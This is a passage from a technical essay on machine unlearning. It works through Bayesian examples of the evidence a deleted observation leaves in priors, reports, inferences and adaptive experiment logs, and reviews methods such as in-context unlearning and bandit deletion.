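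The random offset stays the same between deletions, so ERASE, like SISA, might be vulnerable to people who choose their deletion requests after seeing earlier outputs. Muresanu and colleagues mention this problem but leave it out of their analysis.

Using examples in the prompt also increases the compute needed for every query, because the model has more text to process. The table shows the compute needed for one task, answering questions about sport with the language model LLaMA. The last column gives the number of queries per deletion at which a method needs as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning with retraining.

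| Method | Operations per deletion (trillions) | Operations per query (billions) | Break-even queries per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune one model and retrain it | 71 | 7.0 | |
| SISA with four models | 14 | 27.9 | 2,700 |
| Two examples in the prompt | about 0 | 20.7 | 5,200 |
| Four examples in the prompt | about 0 | 34.5 | 2,600 |

With two examples, each query takes an extra 13.7 billion operations, so the extra computation reaches 71 trillion operations after about 5,200 queries. A busy service could handle that many queries in minutes, so the method suits services with few queries or frequent deletions. Saving up deletion requests also favours retraining, since one retraining can handle the whole batch. The calculation assumes that the model reprocesses the examples for each query. Caching them would reduce the computation per query, but the owner would need to clear the cache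 after a deletion.

ERASE was more accurate than Auto Chain-of-Thought on three of four tasks. It did about as well as fine-tuning with three or four examples on several of 15 tasks but not on others, and Muresanu and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their final version, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2025), also reports performance similar to fine-tuning, with much less computation for deletion. The method deletes only the examples used to adapt the model, so data from its original training remain in its weights.

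### Adding altered examples

*In-context unlearning* uses the prompt to counteract data that are in the weights. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, first released the method in 2023. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a language model on customer records, and one of them gives Alice a "positive" score. To make the model behave as if it had never trained on her record, the company puts the following in front of every query:

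1. Alice's record with a randomly changed score, such as "neutral".
2. Several other records with correct scores.

The altered record reduces the model's confidence in Alice's original score, and the correct records keep that confidence from falling too far and protect other predictions. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works on models that a company can use only through another company's service. It needs less memory than methods that change the weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a 32 GB graphics card was enough, while a standard alternative needed an 80 GB card.

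Pawelczyk and colleagues tested in-context unlearning on four text datasets by fine-tuning models with and without the records to be forgotten. They then measured how well an attacker could use the loss on those records to tell models that had undergone unlearning from models that had never trained on the records. In-context unlearning did as well as methods that change the weights, and sometimes better. Gallipoli and Cagliero (2025) extended the approach to summarization in *In-Context Unlearning for Text Summarization using Large Language Models*.

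Adding an altered record supplies contrary evidence rather than deleting the original record. The test measured loss on the forgotten records, and a model given the added text might match a retrained model on that loss without matching its other predictions. Anyone who can query the model without the added text gets the original model's predictions.

The method is also an odd way to fulfil an erasure request, because the company has to keep Alice's record and include it in every prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest using it as a patch until the owner can update or retrain the model, which seems more reasonable.

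## What does the model still know after the deletion?

A correct division removes only the observation's likelihood, so the model may still predict the deleted result. Often this is because other data support the same conclusion, in which case a model retrained without the observation would predict it too. But the observation may also have influenced the prior, the choice of model or a written report, and the division doesn't remove this influence, which is called residue.

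### Redundant evidence

Suppose a laboratory assigns a probability of 0.1 to a compound being toxic. It tests the compound with an assay that is positive with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.09 if it isn't, so each positive result multiplies the odds of toxicity by 10. After three positives, the probability of toxicity is 0.991. The laboratory then deletes the results one at a time.

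| Positive results left in the model | Probability that the compound is toxic | Probability that another assay would be positive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.516 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.171 |

Each deletion divides the odds of toxicity by 10, but the first lowers the probability by only 0.07 and the last lowers it by 0.43. The probability of 0.917 after the first deletion is correct, since a laboratory that had run only two assays would get the same value.

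If three laboratories had each contributed one result, none could undo the conclusion by withdrawing only its own. The last to withdraw would seem to have the most influence, although all three results had the same weight.

### Predicting the deleted result

One measure of the surviving knowledge is the probability the model gives to the deleted result. With one of the three positives deleted, this probability is 0.83, compared with 0.17 under the prior. Someone who used the model to guess the deleted result would probably be right.

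The owner can calculate this number from the results of the division, as one over the sum of the quotients. Here the quotients are 1.101 for "toxic" and 0.099 for "not toxic", which sum to 1.200, so the number is 1 / 1.200 = 0.833.

We have to compare the model's prediction with the prior's. If the assay were positive for 80% of all compounds, toxic or not, a prediction of 0.8 would not be evidence that any information survived the deletion. In the example, a model with no assay results gives the next one an 83% probability of being negative, so a lack of information does not imply a prediction of 0.5. For continuous measurements, we can compare probability densities in the same way.

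The measure describes how well the model predicts the deleted *result*, which may not be what the owner wants to hide. Suppose the deleted assay had been negative and the two retained ones positive. The model would then give the deleted result a probability of 0.17, well below the prior's 0.83, but it would still give a probability of 0.917 that the compound is toxic, which is the relevant figure if the owner wants to hide the toxicity.

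### Priors fitted to the data

Statisticians often estimate a prior from the same data they then analyse, a practice called *empirical Bayes*. Suppose four groups of patients have results of 0, 0, 0 and 12. Each result is the group's true value plus noise with variance 1, and the true values have a normal prior, also with variance 1. The analyst sets the prior mean to the average result, 3. The prior and the result have equal precision, so each group's estimate is halfway between its result and 3.

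| | Prior mean | First group's estimate | Fourth group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four results | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Divide out the 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fit the prior again to the three zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood of the 12 depends only on the fourth group's true value, so dividing it out changes only that group's estimate. The first group's estimate is still 1.5 because the deleted 12 continues to influence it.

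This residue also makes the deleted result easier to predict. After the division, the model's prediction for the fourth group's result is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 2. After refitting, the mean is 0 and the variance is the same. A result of 12 is improbable in both cases, but about 7 million times more probable after the division than after refitting.

Rawat and colleagues warn that fitting the prior with empirical Bayes can make unlearning even more challenging. The problem disappears if the prior mean is itself an unknown quantity in the model. Call it m and give it a flat prior. This makes the model *hierarchical*, and its full posterior covers m and all four true values together:

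p(m, θ₁, …, θ₄ | all) ∝ p(m) × p(θ₁ | m) p(0 | θ₁) × … × p(θ₄ | m) p(12 | θ₄)

With all four results, the posterior mean of m is 3 and the first group's estimate is 1.5, as before. The 12 now enters the model only through its likelihood, so dividing by p(12 | θ₄) removes it exactly. This leaves the posterior given only the three zeros, in which the mean of m and every group's estimate are 0.

The owner has to keep the joint posterior, including the correlations between m and the true values. A mean-field approximation drops these correlations, so dividing out the 12 would again change only the fourth group's estimate and leave the first at 1.5. Stored variational factors can retain some of the deleted observation's influence for a similar reason.

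The residue doesn't always show in an estimate's mean. Suppose the analyst also fits the prior's variance, by subtracting the noise variance of 1 from the sample variance of 36. The prior is then so wide that the first group's estimate is 0.08, close to the 0 it should be after deletion. But the estimate's variance is 0.97. Refitting to the three remaining results, which are identical, would reduce the prior's variance to zero, and the model would treat the groups as having the same true value.

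### Choices made with the deleted data

Analysts also choose the model itself after looking at the data. An analyst who sees 0, 0, 0 and 12 might conclude that the groups have little in common and estimate each one separately, with a flat prior. The first group's estimate is then 0 with a variance of 1, and deleting the 12 changes neither. If the analyst had seen only the three zeros, they might well have pooled the groups, which would give the same estimate with a variance of 1/3.

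As with the prior mean, the choice can be made part of the model. The analyst gives each candidate model M a probability and updates it when data are deleted:

p(M | retained) ∝ p(M | all) / p(deleted | retained, M)

The divisor for each candidate model M is the probability that M gives to the deleted data when fitted only to the remaining data. The analyst can compute it by dividing out the deleted data's likelihood within M. Models that predicted the deleted data badly become more probable again, but only if the analyst kept them, because division can't restore a probability of zero.

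Feature selection raises the same problem, which is why Cao and Yang scored Zozzle's features again after each deletion.

Analysts often keep some records out of training and use them as a *validation set* to choose a model's settings. These records influence the model but contribute no likelihood, so there is nothing to divide out. Rawat and colleagues point out that dividing out a validation record's likelihood anyway can give a valid distribution that isn't the intended one.

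Suppose an analyst has one training reading of 0 and is choosing between prior means of 0 and 2, with all variances equal to 1. The posterior mean will be 0 or 1, and a validation reading of 3 favours the prior mean of 2. If the analyst is later asked to delete the 3 and divides out its likelihood, the posterior mean moves from 1 to −1, which neither prior would have given. The analyst should instead choose the prior again without the 3.

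A choice that a person made after looking at a graph may be impossible to repeat, because nobody knows what they would have done without the deleted point. Such choices are safer to make with data that nobody will ask to delete, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained their feature extractor on public data. The problem is harder when the deleted result influenced which experiments the laboratory ran next, because the results of those experiments are also data.

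### Reports and other derived records

Deleting a result from a model does not change the summaries a laboratory has already written, the predictions it has saved, or any other model that used the original posterior as its prior.

Some work that used the model's output before the deletion can be corrected in the same way as the model. If a second project used 0.991 as its prior probability that the compound is toxic, the project's owner can also divide the odds by 10, as long as someone recorded which results went into the prior. But if a report contains only the conclusion that the compound is toxic, readers can't tell how much of that conclusion came from the deleted result.

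Reports can also be entered into the model as data. Suppose a colleague reads a report on the three positive assays and enters it as a fourth positive result. The odds on toxicity rise to 1,111 to one. Deleting one of the assays lowers them to 111 to one, a probability of 0.991, which is what the three assays gave on their own. The colleague mistakenly treated the report as independent evidence. Given the assay results, its contents would have been the same whether or not the compound was toxic, so it should not have changed the odds.

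Even a correct deletion can leave the posterior unchanged if the model retains a report of the deleted data. When observations depend on one another, the correct divisor is p(deleted | θ, retained). If the retained data include a report that lists all three positive results, those results are certain whether or not the compound is toxic. The divisor is then 1 in both cases, so the probability of toxicity stays at 0.991 even if the laboratory deletes all three assays. This is correct because someone who had only the report would be just as confident. A deletion request therefore has to cover the reports as well as the original observation.

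### Knowledge that follows from theory

Sometimes a deleted result can be worked out even though nobody kept a copy. Suppose a laboratory deletes a voltage reading of 12 volts but keeps the current, 3 amperes, and the resistance, 4 ohms, whose product is the voltage by Ohm's law. If the model includes this law, it will still predict a voltage close to 12, and the predictive measure will be high. If the model doesn't include the law, the measure may be low even though anyone who knows some physics can still recover the reading, because the measure covers only what can be inferred from the model.

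In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of inference limits even exact unlearning. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. If a user then describes a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues use the term *ununlearning* for bringing back removed knowledge through the context.

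When the user supplies a deleted observation again, a Bayesian model relearns it by ordinary updating, multiplying its likelihood back in. Returning the probability of toxicity to 0.991 takes one more positive assay if two remain and three if none remain.

The paper offers an argument but no experiments. One could object that a user who can supply the missing knowledge doesn't need the model to have it. This objection is good if the user has to supply the dangerous fact itself, but weaker if the model can derive the rest from a harmless description.

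Experiments with language models suggest that both inference and relearning are real concerns. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances from an unnamed city to others at least 2,000 km away. The model then named the city correctly 56% of the time, although no training example had named it. They considered this ability unreliable and unlikely to matter for safety in the models of the time, but GPT-4 was already better at it, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) has since studied related inferences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of language models. The models largely resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the topic, but could answer questions about it when the prompt contained the relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering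 works best for precise facts found in only a few documents, where there is little redundant evidence. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions how much of the resistance came from the missing information. It found that a change to the weights that took little compute and left the models' outputs the same could remove or reverse the filtered models' advantage.

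### Did the deletion work?

After one of the three positive assays is deleted, the probability of toxicity is 0.917. People could reasonably disagree about whether the deletion succeeded.

The deletion arguably succeeded, because the result equals the retained-data posterior, which was the target. The other two assays are legitimate evidence that nobody asked to remove, and ignoring them would make the model less accurate. But the deletion also arguably failed, because the laboratory wanted to remove the model's knowledge that the compound is toxic, and the model still assigns toxicity a fairly high probability.

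Shumailov and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement to two different aims. One is to remove particular data, for privacy, and the other is to remove knowledge whatever its source, for content regulation. Triantafillou and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between untraining and unlearning. Dividing out the likelihood is designed for the first aim, so whether the deletion worked depends on why the laboratory wanted it.

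If the data are bad, the first aim is the right one. Suppose one of the positive results came from a faulty instrument. The laboratory's belief should now be 0.917, and making the model ignorant would waste two good assays. But residue is a problem here, because if the 12 in the four-group example was a typing error, a fitted prior would still distort the other three groups' estimates after the division.

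In cross-validation, the statistician wants to measure what the model still knows after the deletion. A common score adds up the log probability of each omitted observation given the retained data, so a predicted probability of 0.83 for an omitted positive assay counts as a good result. If the prior had been fitted using the omitted observation, the score would be too favourable, because that observation would have helped to predict itself.

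A person who makes an erasure request is usually withdrawing only their own record. But a patient who asks a hospital to delete a diagnosis may mainly want its model to stop predicting that diagnosis. If the model can infer the diagnosis from relatives' records, deleting the patient's own record won't prevent this, even if the division is exact.

When the knowledge is hazardous, the aim is to remove it from the model, so matching a retrained model is not enough. Division may still help if the deleted result was the only strong evidence. If the model contains one positive assay, deleting it reduces the probability of toxicity from 0.526 to 0.1. If it contains three, the owner has to decide how well the model may still predict the result. If the limit is a probability of 0.2, the owner has to delete all three.

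### How much else has to go

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for facts that follow from one another. A model has *deeply unlearned* a fact if the fact cannot be deduced from those the model retains, using a given set of rules. For example, if a model unlearns who a woman's child is but retains who her husband is and that he is the child's father, the unlearned fact is easy to deduce under the paper's rules.

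To prevent a fact from being deduced, at least one premise must be deleted from every way of deducing it. In the voltage example, deleting either the current or the resistance is enough, and Ohm's law can stay. But a fact may follow from others in many ways, so more deletions may be needed. Wu and colleagues tested this with 400 family relationships among 100 fictitious people, where forgetting a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts. They tried four unlearning methods on four language models, and no combination of method and model removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others.

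*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) scores how strongly the retained facts support a deleted fact, taking the model's confidence into account, instead of checking only whether the fact can be deduced. This score is closer to the predictive measure, since lower confidence in the supporting facts should also lower the model's confidence in the conclusion.

The newest work, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), treats each fact as a link between two people or things. A target fact can be recovered if a chain of other links supports it. The method searches the model for these chains and weights each link by the model's confidence in that fact. It then removes a *minimum cut*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it has found.

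The method was tested on 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. The table shows results for one of the five training methods used to remove the facts. The first score for each model measures how much the supporting chains were weakened, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete removal. The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts unchanged | Gemma4-31B: chains weakened | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts unchanged |
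|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The minimum cut was a good compromise for Qwen, but it left many chains fairly strong in Gemma. Even removing only the targets, without trying to remove any supporting facts, weakened the chains considerably. Exact division would not have this side effect, because it does not change the other observations' likelihoods.

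These scores may overstate how much information the models lost, because they measure whether a model can still answer multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, not whether it can recover the target by reasoning. This matters more for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. For such models, *REDaCT* (2026) defines the aim of unlearning to include preventing the model from reconstructing the target indirectly through its written reasoning.

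Removing supporting evidence from training data is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but hard to apply to large datasets because of its cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard a lot of useful material.

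The task gets harder as the list of forbidden facts grows. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of targets from 50 to 200, the average score for weakening the chains in Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets, leaving the minimum cut unable to break them.

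## What remains when the deleted result chose the later experiments?

Laboratories usually look at earlier results before they choose the next experiment, a practice called *adaptive experiment choice*. If someone deletes one of those results, the experiments it prompted are still on record, and the laboratory's choice to run them can be evidence about the deleted result.

### Why the choice normally doesn't matter

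Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound is hazardous. It runs a cheap screen, with result y₁, and then chooses a second experiment a₂ with probability π(a₂ | y₁). The function π is the laboratory's *policy*. The second experiment gives a result y₂. If θ indicates whether the compound is hazardous, the probability of the whole record is

p(y₁, a₂, y₂ | θ) = p(y₁ | θ) × π(a₂ | y₁) × p(y₂ | θ, a₂)

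The middle term doesn't contain θ, so it is the same for a hazardous compound as for a harmless one. It therefore cancels in rescaling, and the posterior is the same as if the laboratory had planned both experiments in advance. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) proves this for a class of adaptive designs in which, among other conditions, each outcome doesn't depend on the history once the parameter and the current design are given. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) uses a similar condition for experiments with many options. The policy may use past outcomes and random numbers, but not the unknown parameters.

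A stopping rule is a policy whose only options are to stop or continue. A Bayesian who repeats a test until it comes out positive therefore reaches the same posterior as one who planned that number of tests and got the same results. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this principle to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. The principle is controversial because standard confidence intervals do depend on the stopping rule, as *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) explains. The lectures also quote Leonard Savage, later a prominent Bayesian, who heard the principle from Barnard in 1952 and at first thought it scandalous that anyone in the profession could propose it.

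The cancellation fails if the policy depends on θ other than through the data, as *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out. If a chemist orders extra tests because of a private tip that the compound is dangerous, the number of tests is itself evidence. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984) warn in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* that even when the cancellation holds, a wrong prior is likely to do more damage if the data determined when to stop.

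### The log as evidence

Now someone deletes y₁, but the laboratory's log still shows that it ran a₂. Since y₁ is unknown, we have to add up the probabilities for every value it could have had:

p(a₂, y₂ | θ) = [ Σ p(y₁ | θ) × π(a₂ | y₁) ] × p(y₂ | θ, a₂)

The sum in brackets is p(a₂ | θ), the probability that the laboratory would run this experiment on a compound of type θ. This probability depends on θ because hazardous compounds screen positive more often, so it no longer cancels.

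Suppose 10% of compounds are hazardous. The screen is positive with probability 0.9 for a hazardous compound and 0.2 for a harmless one, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a compound is hazardous by 4.5. The follow-up test is positive with probability 0.8 for a hazardous compound and 0.4 for a harmless one, so a positive result doubles the odds. If both are positive, the odds are 1/9 × 4.5 × 2 = 1, a probability of 0.5. Dividing out the screen's likelihood reduces the odds to 1/9 × 2 = 2/9, a probability of 0.182.

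If the laboratory runs the follow-up only after a positive screen, anyone who knows the policy can infer from a logged follow-up that the screen was positive. The probability of a follow-up is 0.9 for a hazardous compound and 0.2 for a harmless one, so the log entry restores the full factor of 4.5, and the probability that the compound is hazardous returns to 0.5.

A less predictable policy restores less. Suppose the laboratory runs the follow-up with probability 0.8 after a positive and 0.3 after a negative:

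- p(follow-up | hazardous) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- p(follow-up | harmless) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

The log entry multiplies the odds by 0.75 / 0.40 = 1.875, which gives a probability of 0.294. Because evidence factors multiply, we can compare their logarithms, and log 1.875 is 42% of log 4.5.

The rule for dependent observations gives the same answer. The correct divisor is p(y₁ | θ, a₂), the probability of a positive screen given that a follow-up took place. It is 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96 for a hazardous compound and 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4 for a harmless one, so dividing by it reduces the odds by a factor of 2.4 instead of 4.5. Under the strict policy, the divisor is 1 for both compounds, so deleting the result leaves the odds unchanged.

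A missing follow-up is evidence too. Under the 0.8/0.3 policy, its absence multiplies the odds by 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42.

The log can contain more evidence of a hazard than the deleted reading did. Suppose the screen gives a numerical reading, normally distributed with variance 1 and with mean 2 for hazardous compounds and 0 for harmless ones, and the laboratory follows up every reading above 1. Seeing a follow-up in the log multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.841 / 0.159 = 5.3, whatever the reading was. A reading of 4 had multiplied the odds by 403, so the log restores about 28% of that evidence, measured in log odds. But a reading of 1.2 had multiplied them by only 1.49, so after its deletion, a person who takes the log into account is more confident of a hazard than before.

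The log can even shift the odds the wrong way. Under the 0.8/0.3 policy, some follow-ups come after a negative screen, which divides the odds by 8. If someone deletes that negative result, the log entry for the follow-up still multiplies the odds by 1.875.

### Missing at random

Statisticians know this problem from the study of missing data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the process that caused some data to be missing. First, the data must be *missing at random*, meaning that, given the observed values, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, the parameters of the process that caused the gaps must be distinct from the parameters of interest.

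The outcomes of experiments the laboratory didn't run are missing data. While y₁ is on file, they are missing at random, because the policy for choosing experiments depends only on y₁. Deleting y₁ makes it missing too, so which outcomes are missing now depends on a missing value. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, called a mechanism ignorable if it is a known probabilistic function of *recorded* values, and said that a Bayesian must otherwise model it. Once y₁ is deleted, the mechanism no longer meets this condition. The blog post *Bayesian analysis of data collected sequentially* (2019) gives the corresponding advice to include every variable used by the stopping rule in the model, but a deleted variable can't be included.

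Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that researchers had used the term for two different conditions. One concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, and the other concerns every pattern that could have occurred. Bayesian inference needs only the weaker first condition, along with independent priors for the parameters of the data model and those of the process that creates the gaps. For example, a laboratory might run a routine control test half the time, regardless of the screen's result, and otherwise run test B after a positive and test C after a negative. A control test in the log is then no evidence about the deleted screen result, whereas test B means the result was positive. The owner can therefore check the recorded choice instead of the whole policy.

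Rubin's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and *Conditions for Ignoring the Missing-Data Mechanism in Likelihood Inferences for Parameter Subsets* proposes weaker ones for when only some of the parameters matter. For example, if the follow-up measured solubility, and solubility is independent of the hazard, the deleted screen can't bias the model's estimate of solubility.

The closest parallel to deletion comes from survey sampling. *Ignorable and Informative Designs in Survey Sampling Inference* (Sugden and Smith, 1984) shows that a design that is ignorable when fully known may become informative when the analyst has only part of the information about it. In one example, the sampler sorts a population into groups by unit size and draws a fixed number of units from each. The design is still ignorable if the analyst knows every unit's group. If the analyst knows only the sampled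 units' groups, the design is ignorable when the total number of units in each group was fixed in advance, but not when the sampler fixed the boundaries between groups and let those totals vary.

After a deletion, the laboratory is in the same position as the analyst. The design would become ignorable again if the laboratory kept a summary of y₁ that determines the choice of experiment, but here that summary is "the screen was positive", which is the information someone wanted deleted.

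All these calculations require the policy for choosing experiments, which often nobody has written down. A chemist who chose the follow-up by intuition may not know how likely they would have been to choose it after a negative result. Two people reading the same log can then reach different conclusions. A colleague who knows that the chemist never follows up negative results would put the probability of a hazard at 0.5, while someone who thinks the chemist follows up every result would put it at 0.182.

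### Three possible targets

When earlier results influenced later experiments, "the model as if y₁ had never been used" can mean three things:

1. The posterior that treats the later experiments as fixed and uses only their results.
2. The posterior that also treats the choice of those experiments as evidence.
3. The belief the laboratory would hold if it had never seen y₁ and had gone on to choose its experiments without it.

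The first two both fit the definition of the retained-data posterior, but they differ in whether the retained data include the laboratory's choice of a₂. The table shows them for the example in which both tests were positive, and includes a third policy that follows up half of all compounds regardless of the screen's result.

| | Follow up positives only | Follow up with probability 0.8 or 0.3 | Follow up half at random |
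|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Later experiments treated as fixed | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Choice of experiments treated as evidence | 0.500 | 0.294 | 0.182 |

Dividing by p(y₁ | θ) gives the first target, whether we subtract from stored totals, reweight samples or use another method. Retraining from scratch on the retained results gives the same target, because it doesn't rerun the experiments. The certificates for neural networks use retraining as their standard, so they don't protect against inferences from the choice of experiments. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) uses the same standard for models that keep learning while deletion requests arrive.

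We can reach the second target by dividing by p(y₁ | θ, a₂) or by retraining with p(a₂ | θ) in the likelihood. An amortized network could learn this target if we simulated its datasets under the same policy and sometimes hid the first result.

We can't calculate the third target from the log. Without the screen, the laboratory might not have run the follow-up, which would leave the probability at 0.1, or it might have run a different test, whose result we don't know. We can say only that the laboratory's probability of a hazard would have been 0.1 when averaged over everything that might have happened, because a Bayesian can't expect new data to raise or lower a probability on average.

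The first target has a drawback that doesn't arise when experiments are fixed in advance. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 compounds, of which 100 are hazardous, and follows up only the positives. Of the hazardous compounds, 90 screen positive and 72 of those test positive again at follow-up. Of the 900 harmless ones, 180 screen positive and 72 of those test positive again. If the laboratory then deletes all the screens, half of the compounds with a positive follow-up on file are hazardous, but the first target gives each of them only an 18% probability of being hazardous. The second target gives the correct 50%, but it does so by inferring from the existence of a follow-up that the deleted screen was positive.

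The target the owner should choose depends on why the result was deleted. If the screening instrument was broken and its readings had nothing to do with the compound, p(y₁ | θ) was the same for both types, so the choice of follow-up carried no evidence either. The first target is then correct and well calibrated. If the result was deleted because of an erasure request or because the finding was hazardous, the result was real, and the second target measures how much of it a well-informed reader can still infer.

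### Active learning

In *active learning*, a program chooses which examples to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, study deletion from such a program. Theirs fits a linear classifier to a stream of inputs and requests the label of an input x only if

xᵀA⁻¹x > threshold

Here A is a starting matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs already labelled. The left-hand side is large when the program has few labels for similar inputs. To delete a labelled example, the program subtracts that example's contribution from the stored sums, as in linear regression.

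Suppose x is a single number, A starts at 1, the threshold is 0.3 and four inputs all equal 1. The left-hand side is 1, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the program requests the first three labels and skips the fourth. Deleting the first example leaves the model with two labels. A program that had never received that example would have computed 1/3 for the fourth input and requested its label, giving it three.

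The subtraction is therefore not exact removal under the usual definition. Lu and colleagues propose a different standard, which compares the result with training on only the examples the system had stored, minus the deleted ones. They argue that this protects privacy well enough because an attacker can't learn about an input that the system never used or stored. The deletion is exact by this standard, and the system needs to store only a small part of a large dataset. They cite a 2025 proof that exact deletion from a linear classifier, under the usual definition, requires storing the whole dataset.

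The method works because the rule for requesting labels ignores the labels. Every remaining example would still qualify after a deletion, and the list of requests contains no evidence about a deleted label beyond what the inputs provide. Rules that use the labels can be more accurate, but they lack this property, because a deletion may disqualify an example that qualified before.

Lu and colleagues also point out that retraining is a reasonable standard for privacy only if the retained data contain little information about the deleted data. This applies well beyond active learning. A laboratory that follows up only positive screens violates the assumption, because each follow-up in its log implies that the screen was positive.

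Gupta and colleagues studied adaptive deletion requests, where the choice of what to delete depends on earlier results, and *Forget Unlearning* (2022) also models them formally. The problem here is different because earlier results in a laboratory affect which measurements are made later, even if they don't affect what is deleted.

### Bandits

The *multi-armed bandit* is the simplest model of adaptive choice. It has several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, each with an unknown average reward. In *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first study of deletion in the offline version, where a program must pick the best arm using a log of past choices and rewards.

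Their program gives each arm a cautious score:

score = average reward − √( ln(m/τ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of rewards from that arm, m is the number of arms and τ is a small number, set in the theorems to one over the size of the log. It picks the arm with the highest score. With 3,000 records and five arms, an arm with 100 rewards averaging 0.5 scores 0.281. Deleting 20 average rewards leaves the average at 0.5 but lowers the score to 0.255, because the program trusts arms with fewer data less.

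The definition of deletion is the (ε, δ) guarantee used in certified removal, applied to the chosen arm instead of the model's weights. Ye and colleagues combine two ways of meeting it when k rewards from one arm have to go:

- *Rollback* subtracts the rewards from the stored average and count, then computes the score again. This is exact.
- The *Gaussian mechanism* keeps the old score and adds normal noise with standard deviation 1.5 × (k/n) × γ, where γ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

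The algorithm adds noise only if the deleted rewards came from the arm it currently prefers and γ is below a threshold. Otherwise it uses rollback. Noise can be better for choosing an arm because the old score is still based on all n rewards. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the expected loss from choosing a worse arm is at most about 1/√(n − k) with rollback and 1/√n + kγ/n with noise, unless the best arm has so few rewards that its uncertainty dominates. Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can bring the worst-case loss below about e^(−ε)/√(n − k). Rollback is therefore close to the best possible in several settings when ε is small.

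In tests that deleted rewards from the best arm, the combined algorithm's loss was 35–77% lower than with noise alone for logs of at least 2,200 records, and 4–23% lower than with rollback alone for logs of up to 1,300. But the cases that favour noise have weak guarantees. With 3,000 records spread equally over five arms and 80 deletions, the experiments' threshold is a γ of about 0.42. If δ is 10⁻⁵, the algorithm adds noise only when ε is above about 11.6, and an ε that high gives almost no protection. An owner who wants a strong guarantee would nearly always use exact subtraction.

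The paper does not model adaptive logs, in which earlier rewards influence later choices of arm. In one of its two settings, the number of rewards from each arm is fixed in advance. In the other, a fixed policy draws each arm at random, independently of earlier rewards. The paper also assumes that people choose which records to delete without regard to the rewards.

Still, one of its methods treats choices as evidence. In the second setting, if the policy draws the best arm more than half of the time, the program can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent arm. In a test with 900 records, where the policy chose the best arm about 77% of the time, this reduced the loss from 0.0120 to 0.0008.

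In practice, a policy that usually picks the best option has probably learned from earlier rewards. Suppose a website shows two advertisements 500 times each, finds that A gets more clicks, and shows A another 5,000 times. If the owner deletes the first 1,000 records, A is still the most frequently shown advertisement, because the deleted clicks led the website to show it more. Dividing out the likelihood of those records removes them exactly from the posterior, but a rule that picks the most frequently shown advertisement still picks A.

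In Bayesian optimisation, a deleted result can also leave traces in the later trials. The method searches for the best setting of, say, a chemical process by fitting a model, often a Gaussian process, and using it to choose a promising setting for the next trial. Later trials tend to cluster around the best earlier ones, so deleting the best result can leave a ring of trials around its location. In reinforcement learning, where a system's actions determine most of its own training data, Ye and colleagues report that work on unlearning has mainly tried to remove whole environments rather than single records. They list it as a direction for extending their own method.

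### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to delete every experiment that the deleted result influenced. In the screening example, this returns the probability of a hazard to 0.1 but discards a valid follow-up result. In a long series where each choice used all the earlier results, deleting the tenth of 1,000 results would mean deleting the next 990 too. The laboratory can keep some later results if it recorded which earlier results each choice depended on. The laboratory also has to conceal whether there was a follow-up, because a log that shows no follow-up is evidence of a negative screen.

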